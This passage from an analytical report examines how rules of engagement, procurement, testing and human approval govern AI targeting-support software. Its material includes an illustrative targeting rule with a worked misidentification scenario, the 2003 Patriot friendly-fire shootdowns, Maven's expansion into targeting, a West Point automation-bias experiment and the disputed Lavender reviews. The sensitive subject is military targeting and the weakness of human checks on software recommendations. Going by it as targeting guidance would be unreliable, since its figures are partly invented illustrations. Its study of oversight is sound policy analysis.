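Another objection is that the rules apply too late. American doctrine defines them as directives on when forces will start or continue "combat engagement". By then, software may have searched the images, discarded some as clutter and ranked the rest. The Sanremo handbook's model checklist for targeting has the same weakness. Its eleven steps cover the authority to attack, the no-strike list, the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. The checklist has a space at the top for the target's description and coordinates, but none of the steps involves checking whether these are correct.

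The rules on identification partly make up for this. Rule 31 D can prohibit staff from using information from a named source to identify targets, and a drafter could presumably name a piece of software as the source. But the Army handbook advises drafters to keep tactics, doctrine and safety procedures out of rules of engagement, because troops have to understand and remember the rules under stress. Instructions on which image to open, or how to test a new software version, would fit better in a unit's standard operating procedure.

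In November 2024, legal, military and technical experts worked through a fictional case at the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, to test whether traditional numbered rules could carry instructions specific to AI. According to the institute's *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives* (2025), they agreed that rules of engagement remain fundamental, but that AI's complexity and unpredictability may require separate directives written for the context. The institute's summary, *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* (2025), also calls for risk assessments and continuing training for operators. The experts partly agree with Vestner, who also expects rules of engagement to refer to other directives and manuals.

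### An illustrative rule

The following rule is an illustration that no force has issued, and its figures are invented. It uses a spare rule number in the Sanremo series on identification.

Rule 31 G (illustration): Staff may attack a target that an AI decision-support system has recommended only if they meet these conditions.

1. Target type: the target is a mobile missile launcher, an air-defence radar or an ammunition store. Staff may not use the system to select people.
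2. Area: the target is in Zone North and outside any town or village.
3. Age of data: at the time of approval, the newest image is no more than 30 minutes old for a vehicle, or 48 hours for a building. For a building, an analyst has also checked within the past 30 days what people use it for.
4. Independent confirmation: an analyst has identified the target from a source that the system did not use.
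5. Approval: the brigade commander approves the attack. If the target is within 500 metres of an inhabited building, the decision goes to the divisional commander.
6. Suspension: staff stop acting on recommendations for a type of target if they have rejected three of the last 20 as misidentified, or if a strike on such a recommendation hits the wrong object. They stop using the whole system after a software update until the division has tested the new version. Only the divisional commander can lift a suspension.

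Suppose that at 14:10 the system recommends an attack on a missile launcher on a farm track in Zone North, with a confidence score of 0.91. The screen lists two sources, a drone image from 13:52 and an intercepted radio signal. The target type and the area meet the conditions. The image is 18 minutes old and remains valid until 14:22. But the system has already used the radio signal to make its recommendation, so the analyst cannot count it as confirmation and asks for a second drone.

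The drone arrives at 14:31. The first image has expired by then, but the new video is current. It shows a lorry with a steel mast and several men lowering a pipe into the ground to drill a well. With the mast folded down, the lorry had looked like a launcher carrying a missile. The analyst rejects the target. This is the third misidentification among the last 20 launcher recommendations, so the staff stop acting on them and go back to searching for launchers themselves. They can still use the system for radars and ammunition stores.

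Without the fourth condition, the brigade commander could have approved the strike at 14:10, because the image was recent, the target was in the right zone and no village was nearby. Finding the error took 21 minutes, in which a real launcher could have fired and driven away. The force must either accept that delay or keep drones close enough to shorten it. If it has too few drones, analysts will come under pressure to treat a second look at the same image as confirmation.

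Unless someone has measured how often the system is normally wrong, drafters can only guess at a suitable suspension threshold. If 5 per cent of the launcher recommendations are wrong and analysts catch every mistake, a run of 20 will contain three or more errors about 8 per cent of the time by chance. If 20 per cent are wrong, this rises to about 79 per cent. The threshold would therefore catch a serious loss of accuracy fairly quickly, but it would also cause some needless suspensions.

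Only some of this belongs in rules of engagement. Limits on target types, areas and approval levels are standard, and the conditions on data and confirmation resemble existing rules on identification. The test after a software update is closer to a safety procedure, so it may fit better in a separate directive. The rule also does not govern the order in which the system presents its recommendations.

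### The Australian drafts

The Australian Army article on The Cove about commanders who have ninety seconds to decide ends with five draft procedures for units:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and any warning about the origin of the data. The commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike.
- Staff flag a recommendation if the origin of the training data is unknown, if it comes from an ally, or if the model has had a recent update.
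- A second person in authority must agree to strikes above a threshold, such as a certain likelihood of harm to civilians.
- A legal officer asks five set questions. The first is whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
- After a strike, the unit records the model, the confidence score and the checks made. A higher formation reviews these records together.

The second authority or the legal officer could stop a strike. The flag only changes what staff must document and when they must review the strike, and expressly does not stop it. After a software update, the illustrative rule suspends the system, while the Australian draft lets staff continue with a warning. The Australian approach is more practical if updates arrive every week, because suspension would leave the unit without its software much of the time. Suspension makes more sense if updates are rare or if the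 new version has never run in the area.

None of the drafts sets a maximum age for images or provides for taking a faulty system out of use. The drafts also let each unit set its own thresholds. This allows units to use local knowledge, but two neighbouring units could treat the same recommendation differently.

In the article's scenario, the legal officer has only 30 seconds to advise, which leaves six seconds for each of the five questions. There would be no time to send another drone. Under the illustrative rule, the strike could go ahead only if someone had confirmed the target before the 90 seconds began. The scenario allows for this, because an allied intelligence cell had already spent 16 hours studying the target's routine.

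The Australian drafts also cover things the illustrative rule leaves out. They create a record that investigators could use to find every strike that relied on a particular model. One of the legal officer's questions is whether Australia's own rules of engagement permit the strike, whatever standard the ally built into the tool. Reading out the confidence score seems less useful, because a commander who hears "point nine four" may take it as a 94 per cent chance that the target is correct, and the score may not mean that. A unit could use most of these procedures to carry out a rule like 31 G.

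### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Rule 31 G would not have applied if the launcher had been about to fire on the brigade. Under American rules, commanders always keep the right and duty to defend their units, whatever limits apply to the mission. In 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado while exercising that right. Patriot's software used criteria that people had programmed rather than learning from data, but its crew, like the users of newer tools, had to decide whether to trust the label it had given an object.

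At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. Its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they shot down the Tornado, killing both airmen.

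The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The software identified missiles by their flight path and other features. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began to descend. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

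The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence at an object classified in this way, and the board found that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. Firing doctrine and training made a mistake more likely by teaching crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but on generic threats and with little attention to false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

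Several other safeguards had failed too. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted identification code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had less information about surrounding aircraft.

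*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command's investigation found the crew had fired "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement". The British defence minister Ivor Caplin also told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules, and stressed that there was no single cause (Hansard, 2004). The crew obeyed their rules and still killed two allies, because the rules relied on a label that the software applied too broadly. A stricter rule requiring headquarters to confirm the target would have been hard to follow without a direct link. The commanders could have kept the battery switched off until its communications equipment arrived, but that would have left the ground troops it was protecting exposed to missiles.

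A Patriot missile also killed a US Navy pilot, Nathan White, during the same war. The Register (2004) reported that White was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The AI Incident Database, which reproduces another Register article, *Patriot missile* (2004), describes the case as a misclassification followed by approval to fire. Requiring approval gives little protection if the approver sees the same wrong label as the crew.

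The changes Britain announced after the Tornado inquiry were mostly to its own aircraft and procedures. The head of Strike Command, the RAF's operational command, recommended that every aircraft test its identification equipment with a control authority after take-off and have a cockpit warning for every way the equipment could fail. The inquiry board called for closer coordination between the staffs who plan and run operations in shared airspace. Britain was carrying out these recommendations by May 2004. It was up to the Americans to change the Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement and training. The British summary lists no such changes, only a request that liaison officers follow up on what the United States did.

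The US Army could have sent its Patriot batteries a new rule the next morning, but working out exactly what had gone wrong took much longer. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, the British investigation lasted twelve months, and notifying the families delayed publication by another two. The investigators had to wait for a study of the Tornado's identification equipment and had trouble getting American technical data in a format that British systems could read.

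## Why do capability and procedure diverge?

Capability and procedure diverge partly because developers change software every few weeks, while the Pentagon changes its doctrine every few years. Writing rules faster would help, but a force that wrote them very quickly could still buy targeting software without planning how people will oversee it, use it before anyone knows where it fails, and reward the officers who field it soonest. There is also a serious argument that procedures should not follow the tools too closely.

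### Releases and revisions

If a supplier updates a targeting tool every 14 days, it will release 21 versions in the 300 days that a full doctrine revision takes, and seven during a 100-day change. Real intervals vary a lot. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that the 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors developed the Maven Smart System in 90-day cycles timed to match military exercises. At that pace, a full revision would span only three versions. But Inside Defense quotes an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as saying that Maven was receiving thousands of updates a week. The official was presumably counting small changes, while Probasco describes versions that soldiers tried out together.

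Developers have good reasons to update quickly. Operators of the Lionfish, an underwater drone, used to take out its software, mail it to engineers and get it back six months later (Taylor, 2024, *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*). The news site Verdict reports that a Navy project cut the time for updating the models in such drones from six months to a few days. In 2026 the Navy signed a $99.7 million contract for software that would let minesweeping drones learn to recognise new mines in days, for use in the Strait of Hormuz (Tom's Hardware, *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*). If a drone misses a new type of mine for six months, the ships behind it are in danger, so slowing software releases to match the pace of doctrine updates would be a bad way to close the gap.

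Most releases probably don't need a new rule. An analyst's instructions have to change if a new version no longer recognises lorries under tarpaulins, but not if it only loads maps faster. If one in ten of the 21 releases affects how staff should check a target, doctrine falls about two changes behind during a revision. A unit can rewrite its checklist overnight, but only after someone has worked out which releases affect it and what they changed.

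The US Army's *Adaptive Edge* describes software readiness officers who work with every division and corps and keep soldiers' systems up to date. These officers could include a short note with each release, listing what the new version does differently and which checks it affects. Writing rules faster would therefore help with frequent updates, mainly in unit instructions rather than doctrine.

### Buying the software

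Many of the questions that procedures must cover, such as what a system is for, where it works, and how a user can overrule it, first come up when the Pentagon buys the system. If the office that runs the purchase does not settle them, doctrine writers and units have to find the answers themselves.

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the Pentagon's rules for buying software, mainly the Software Acquisition Pathway, make programme offices deal with such questions. They compared two invented programs, Targeting AI and a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. Targeting AI combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person. It has to run on local hardware because its connection to headquarters may fail.

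They then took both programs through the pathway's planning phase, in which a programme office writes its strategies for buying, testing, protecting and supporting the software. They searched about 20 policy and guidance documents, collected in November 2025, for guidance on data, testing, security, upkeep after fielding, and human oversight. They rated the guidance "explicit" if it gave a team something definite to do, "partial" if it was relevant but too general to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was none.

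The targeting program's guidance was rated explicit only on testing and partial in the other four areas. The Pentagon has published much about human oversight, including its ethical principles and a strategy for carrying them out, but the pathway does not require an oversight plan. It also has no fixed review, before development begins, to check that a person will be able to supervise, override or switch off the software. The program office decides whether to plan for this.

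The guidance on upkeep has a similar weakness. It calls for monitoring after fielding but sets no accuracy threshold below which a model should be retrained or reapproved. Lugo and Davis warn that a team may therefore treat a substantially changed model as an ordinary software update. The rules also do not clearly require a record of the data and model used in each release. Without one, investigators might be unable to tell whether a bad recommendation came from a hacked program, corrupted training data or a faulty component from another supplier.

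Existing guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner. This comparison is limited evidence, because the flight planner was given established data, transparent logic and repeatable results, which excluded most of the difficulties under study. Still, it suggests that the pathway suits conventional software well.

The study is also limited because one person made all the ratings. Since both programmes are fictional, it cannot show what real programme offices do, and a good office may well write an oversight plan that nobody asked for. Lugo and Davis accept that such local adaptation can be useful, but they worry that good solutions won't spread beyond the offices that find them. They recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with required content on data, retraining and oversight.

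Closing this gap requires a new rule, but slow drafting does not seem to have caused it. The pathway's core instruction dates from October 2020, the same year as the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Five years would have been enough time to add a requirement for an oversight plan. Governments also have a quicker option than rewriting the pathway. They can put requirements for transparency, testing and safety into calls for tender and contracts, as *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) points out.

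A program's formal status can also delay training. Soldiers had been using Maven for years without a unified plan for teaching it. The Army is adding Maven to its courses through separate efforts, and *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (US Army) explains that these will merge into one training plan as the Army makes Maven a system of record.

### Testing before fielding

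Even a careful programme office cannot document a system's limits if nobody has measured them. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) argues that states are putting military AI into use before anyone has tested it reliably and independently. The duties to verify targets and limit civilian harm assume that attackers can foresee how their weapons and methods will perform. Without adequate tests, neither the lawyers who review a system nor the commanders who use it can predict its performance. The paper adds that withdrawing a bad system later is not a sufficient safeguard, because a force may already have used it against people.

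The argument is strongest for weapons that act without a person. When software only recommends a target, staff can comply with the law by confirming the target from other evidence, even if they know little about the software's error rate. But if they rely on the software because they have no time to look for other evidence, they need to know how often it is wrong. Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states put safeguards in place, which would also stop uses in which staff confirm every target properly.

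Learning systems are hard to certify once and for all, partly because their behaviour in untested conditions is hard to predict. An engineer can test a fuel calculator at several speeds and be fairly sure how it will behave at the speeds in between, because the formula is known. An image model has no formula that a tester can read, and it may recognise a launcher in sun and in rain but miss it in low sun on wet ground. Testers therefore have to estimate its reliability from samples.

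Testing soon requires large samples. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 test images, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate under the same conditions is below 1 per cent. Four types of terrain, three types of weather, and day and night make 24 combinations, so testing each one to this standard would take 7,200 correctly labelled images, and more if the model made any mistakes. A supplier can quickly run the same images through every new version, but the results reveal little about how the model would perform in a country or against a type of camouflage that the images don't show.

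Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that frequent updates can improve a model where soldiers are testing it and make it worse elsewhere. If developers train a model on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in Europe, repeated adjustment can fit it too closely to European conditions. It may then do badly in the tropics, even though its training data included them. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

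*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) argues that one legal review before fielding is no longer enough, because a machine-learning model can change afterwards. Developers can retrain even a model that doesn't learn by itself in the field. The paper also argues that established testing methods are still useful for AI but need adapting, and that developers and armed forces have often skipped or shortened them to save time. If so, part of the testing gap comes from choices that governments could reverse, and part from the difficulty of representing a battlefield in advance.

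Writing rules faster does not close the gap, because testing whether a system meets a rule can take much longer than drafting it. In an afternoon, an officer can draft a rule that sets a maximum error rate, but collecting the images needed to test a model against it may take months.

### Tools that take on new jobs

Users can change what a program is used for without changing its code. Suppose a headquarters has approval to use software that sorts drone images by what they show. An analyst starts with the images that have the highest confidence scores. A colleague adds a filter for vehicles near a supply road, because many of those have turned out to be military. The shift leader then puts the top 20 on a slide headed "priority targets". The software now helps to rank targets, although the supplier hasn't updated it and none of these steps seemed large enough to need approval.

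Maven changed in a similar way on a larger scale. It began as a tool for analysing video, and operators experimented with it until it became a targeting tool. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and argue that such a change should trigger a new legal review, because the original review covered a different use. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a summary of Probasco's study, credits the project's leaders for the same change. They started with the needs of intelligence analysts and changed direction when they saw a chance to improve artillery targeting.

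The two accounts are compatible. CSET's shows that senior leaders knew about the change and wanted it, so the wider use of Maven was not an accident that better supervision would have prevented. The important question, which neither account addresses, is whether anyone reassessed the risks when the purpose changed.

Maven's functions have continued to grow. Palantir representatives told Janes in May 2026 that parts of the underlying platform can be automated so that a person only approves the target and the system connects sensor to weapon. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that in trials, a soldier on the ground approved and passed on targeting information by phone or tablet. A procedure written for analysts at a bank of screens would not suit that soldier, who may be unable to open the original image.

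Soldiers can now also add functions themselves. CSIS describes a tool in Maven that lets users build and release functions based on language models without writing code. An intelligence battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division used Maven to build tools that track its personnel and equipment. Charles Davis, the warrant officer who made them, explained, "No one told me I couldn't" (DefenseScoop, *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools*). The tools began to spread to the brigade above the battalion.

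Counting lorries in a motor pool is a sensible use of the software, and a review of several months would have wasted time. But soldiers can build tools at any time, so if a homemade tool starts to rank targets, there may be no supplier release to prompt a review. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, told DefenseScoop that technical safeguards usually catch soldiers who try something they shouldn't, such as intelligence work on a platform that isn't ready for it. This is somewhat reassuring, but his office can only count the attempts it catches.

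New rules would help here if somebody noticed the new use. It would be more reliable to list the functions a tool may perform and require a named officer to approve any others. Maven could enforce some of this, because it can already restrict data and tailor its screens to a user's role. An analyst could then build a tool to count vehicles but would need permission to send its results to the people who nominate targets.

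### Secrecy and loose definitions

Secrecy makes it harder to write good procedures because their writers may not know how the software fails. A supplier may treat a model's design as a trade secret, and a command may classify the results of an operation. Human Rights Watch lists both kinds of secrecy among the causes of "opacity", along with missing documentation and the difficulty of tracing how a model reached its output. All of these could hinder a procedure writer who is trying to find out why a program misidentified a lorry.

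Useful lessons can get lost even inside the Pentagon. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the plan to connect sensors and commanders across the armed services, to which Maven is now central. In an April 2025 report cited by CSIS, it found restrictive rules on data and "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned". If one command has learned that a model performs poorly in dust, another may have to discover it again.

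Persi Paoli and Afina accept that states may want to keep their AI doctrine secret, and suggest publishing a short, unclassified summary to build trust. A summary would help legislators and outside experts, but the officers who write instructions need the details, so distributing the doctrine more widely within the classified network would help them more.

Vague definitions also let people disagree about whether a rule applies at all. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise labels such as "human-in-the-loop" for not describing how systems behave. They also object to definitions that set extreme conditions for what counts as an autonomous weapon. One influential definition covers only systems that can expand their abilities beyond human expectations without human help, which excludes almost everything now in use.

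Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose two tests instead. A system would need extra oversight if it relies on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentification or drift, and if that machine learning contributes to decisions about lethal force, even just by giving advice. Both tests concern what a system does, and Maven would clearly meet them. But they call all such systems lethal autonomous weapons, including software that leaves the decision to a person, which adds to the confusion they want to clear up.

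Writing rules faster would not make them less vague. Some of the vagueness is deliberate, as in the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09. Faster drafting would help only after officials agree on what a rule should cover, and their disagreements are often about policy rather than wording.

### Rewards for speed

The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, rewards speed. In a memorandum on AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth adopts the principle that "speed wins" and considers moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", a term the memorandum does not define (Department of War, 2026).

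The memorandum turns this into several orders. The chief digital and AI office must make the latest commercial models available within 30 days of public release, and the ability to meet this deadline becomes a main criterion for buying models. Officials must remove "blockers" in areas that include test and evaluation, certification and contracting. A new Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

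The board's powers limit what new procedures can achieve. If the Pentagon changed its own instructions to require an oversight plan for every targeting programme, as Lugo and Davis advise, the board could apparently waive the plan for any urgent project. Only Congress could impose a requirement that the board cannot waive. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a framework for programme managers, discusses the 30-day requirement alongside binding provisions in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. A manager who has to satisfy both cannot ask the board to waive the act.

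The memorandum may also weaken the one area that Lugo and Davis rated as explicit. That rating depended on supplementary testing guidance from the Chief Digital and AI Office. The memorandum orders that office to speed up AI projects and to bring all AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy. Lugo and Davis collected their documents two months before the memorandum, so their study does not show whether the testing guidance remained in effect.

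Managers also respond to what their superiors measure. Hegseth gave the AI office 30 days to define measures of how fast its leading projects deploy AI, with reports at least monthly after that, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. Following a wrong recommendation adds as much to the usage figure as following a correct one. Hegseth's memorandum requires no monthly report on how many units have up-to-date instructions. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink likewise tells every leader to "dismantle barriers".

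There is a good argument for urgency. Enemies adapt, and soldiers can die because a useful tool is awaiting approval. Some approvals also do more to protect an office's routine than to prevent harm. The memorandum also directs each service chief and regional commander to appoint someone to develop tactics and AI tools together, and calls for staff to redesign old procedures around current technology. These changes could well reduce the number of tools that no rule covers.

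Faster rule-writing is less likely to help where a rule requires a check that staff have no time to make. Commanders under pressure to shorten every process may remove the check instead of adding analysts. Human Rights Watch argues that a force which has created its own time pressure cannot use it as an excuse for neglecting precautions. On this view, a commander who chooses a faster method must also keep enough time to verify the targets it produces. Writing rules faster does not change commanders' incentive to remove checks, and staff under the same pressure may produce weaker rules sooner.

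### The case for leaving procedures general

The gap between tools and written procedures is not always a fault. A requirement to confirm a target from an independent source applies equally to an informant's report, a radar track and a model's output, and it will still make sense when the model is obsolete. Probasco describes Maven as helping operators decide faster within accepted Army doctrine. At least 21 companies contributed software to it, and developers added and removed suppliers during the project. If doctrine had described each supplier's algorithm, the Army would have had to rewrite it whenever the suppliers changed.

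A detailed rule can also become wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose an instruction lets staff forward any detection with a confidence score above 0.90. In the current version of the software, 95 per cent of such detections are correct. The next version calculates scores differently, and only 80 per cent are correct. Staff who follow the instruction will now forward 20 errors per hundred detections instead of five. A general instruction to confirm each detection would have been less affected by the change.

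Writing detailed rules early also risks preserving a first guess. If a headquarters had written a full manual for Maven in its first years, the manual would have covered labels on drone video, and much of it would have been useless once the system began to match targets with weapons. Detail does not make a procedure safe, either. In 2003, American Patriot crews had detailed drills that taught them to fire quickly and trust the system. Persi Paoli and Afina describe doctrine as a record of good practice drawn from experience, so some experience has to come first. The Pentagon's chief information officer (DoD CIO) similarly wants policy to keep pace with new software, but bases it on methods that have already worked at lower levels.

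Units in the field can learn much faster than a headquarters. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm's performance had dropped when the weather changed. They talked to the developers, who quickly improved it. The 90-day cycle also let the corps change its working methods along with the software. The overnight retraining for Ukraine in 2022 was faster still. No doctrine working group could have reacted that fast, and a rule freezing the software until one had met would have left soldiers with the worse version.

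Probasco's account of the corps is strong evidence that units can improve a tool quickly, but weaker evidence that they can do so safely. Probasco chose the corps as a success story and relied heavily on interviews with people involved in it. The corps also had unusually capable leaders, who understood the technology, military operations and government contracting. The main achievement reported is efficiency, which is easier to observe in a war than accuracy. The organisers of an exercise know what every practice target is, so they can tell soldiers when they have picked the wrong one. In a war, an analyst finds out at once if the software is slow but may never learn that a warehouse it flagged as a target was full of food.

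The case for local learning is therefore strong for problems that users can see, such as a confusing screen or a model that loses vehicles in fog, but weak for rare mistakes. Suppose one in 200 recommendations is wrong for the same hidden reason, and a unit handles 100 a month. The unit will encounter such an error every two months on average and, if it notices the error at all, will probably put it down to bad luck. A headquarters collecting reports from 20 such units could see ten a month and notice that they have something in common.

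General doctrine works well if someone at a lower level is responsible for supplying the details. Those details can go in an instruction that applies to one version of the software and expires when the next arrives. The instruction would record where testers have tried that version and which objects the software confuses, and the unit could add what it learns. Doctrine would then need to change only when the work changes, for instance when a program that used to find targets starts to set the order in which people see them.

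## Does human approval catch the machine's errors?

Most procedures for targeting software rely on a person to approve what it recommends. Approval can catch errors if that person has evidence the software did not use and enough time to examine it. It is much less clear how often military staff catch errors this way in practice. The most direct recent experiment tested cadets with a short survey, and the best-known account of approval in a war, from Gaza, is disputed.

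People can misjudge a machine's advice through automation bias, the tendency to accept its output without checking it enough, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject its advice even when the advice is good. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 trusted a wrong label. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives an example of algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although the ship's combat system had, according to the paper, correctly identified it as civilian. A procedure that simply tells staff to distrust software could therefore cause errors as well as prevent them.

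### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues ran their experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets who were taking a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people who had done the same task in 2022, as part of Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. To match the cadets, they chose only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

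Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an enemy, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In the five easier rounds, a careful participant could still work out the answer by comparing the picture with a guide. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely invisible.

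Participants first gave their own answer, then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still undergoing testing and training. The recommendation could be right or wrong, which made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no recommendation. Participants were randomly assigned to a condition in each round.

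| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice from an "extensively tested" adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer after advice from an adviser "still undergoing testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an estimated share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

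The last row is the most useful, because people can follow wrong advice only when the AI is wrong. Wrong advice misled the cadets about one time in twelve and the public almost one time in five. These estimates allow for differences in practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The cadets' figure is rather uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 per cent) because they made only 20 such mistakes, but the gap between the groups is statistically significant.

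The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often on the advice of a well-tested adviser as on that of an untested one, and made little distinction between AI and human advisers. The public hardly reacted to how well the adviser had been tested or whether it was an AI or a human.

The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion looks doubtful, because "rejecting" advice meant not changing one's answer, and the totals seem to include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 easier rounds should have included advice. The paper counts 516, which is close to the full total. If agreements were included, a cadet who recognised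 an enemy aircraft, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms. The figures for automation bias are sounder, since they count only participants who abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. They would be somewhat higher if they excluded rounds in which the participant and the AI had made the same mistake.

### From a survey to a targeting cell

The cadets in the experiment committed to an answer before they saw the recommendation, a safeguard that real software often lacks. An analyst who opens a targeting display usually sees the box labelled "launcher" before looking at the lorry inside it. The cadets might have made more mistakes if they had worked in that order.

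About half the advice was also wrong, so an alert participant could soon notice that the adviser was unreliable. If targeting software makes a mistake once in 50 recommendations, its user may approve dozens of good ones before the first bad one and will probably have stopped looking closely by then. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people failed to catch significantly more errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. More accurate software may therefore make fewer mistakes while making each one more likely to get past the reviewer.

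In the easier rounds, the picture contained the evidence of a mistake. But in targeting, a recommendation can be wrong because the image is old or because the lorry belongs to a farmer, and looking more closely at the lorry will not reveal either error. The survey also could not measure errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the machine did not alert them to it. These may be the most dangerous errors for civilians, for example when the machine fails to flag a family in a building.

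The cadets were not under fire, and no officer was waiting for the next target. They spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, whereas an analyst's shift may last 12 hours. They were also students at the start of their careers. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with sergeants, older officers and other services, and using teams to study what happens when an organisation's own procedures lead people to trust the software too much.

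It is also unclear why the cadets did better. The paper suggests that their training helped, but notes that the study cannot prove this. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the survey three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public's practice score of 52 per cent was little better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to doubt their own answers. A gap between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. But if AI education were the main explanation, one would expect people who knew more about AI to be less likely to follow wrong advice, and the model does not show this.

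Other recent work with military participants mostly measures opinions. Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow surveyed American cadets about AI in 2024. In 2025 Lushenko published a conjoint experiment, in which US military participants judged invented options that differed in several features at once. Kahn and colleagues summarise this work as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how forces should use and oversee it. These views are encouraging, but an officer who believes in careful oversight can still approve a bad target when tired. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population.

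### Lavender and Gospel

The Israeli military's use of AI in Gaza is the most cited case of approval becoming a formality. The military has used Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender to help identify people. In *'Lavender'* (2024), an article for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, Yuval Abraham reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked before authorising a bombing. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the check was mainly to make sure the target was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

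If this account is accurate, about 100 of every 1,000 names would be wrong, and the review could catch only one kind of mistake. An officer who listened for a man's voice might remove the women from the list but would approve a male civilian whose phone use resembled a militant's. The online magazine Responsible Statecraft repeats the claim that approval took seconds and describes the people involved as "laundering algorithmic decisions with a veneer of authorization".

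The Israel Defense Forces rejected this account in an April 2024 statement. They denied that AI identified militants, described the software as a database for comparing intelligence, and said their rules require analysts to verify each target independently. That requirement does not prove that analysts followed it during a heavy bombing campaign, and the army has not published records of how long their reviews took. The testimony of six anonymous officers also does not show how common the 20-second reviews were.

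Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. That would shift responsibility to the commanders, but the problem would remain. If commanders lower the score at which a name goes on the list, the list grows and more of the names on it are likely to be wrong. A reviewer lower in the chain of command sees one name at a time and may not know that the threshold has changed. Both accounts may be partly true, since a longer list also leaves less time to review each name.

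### How many people would a proper review need?

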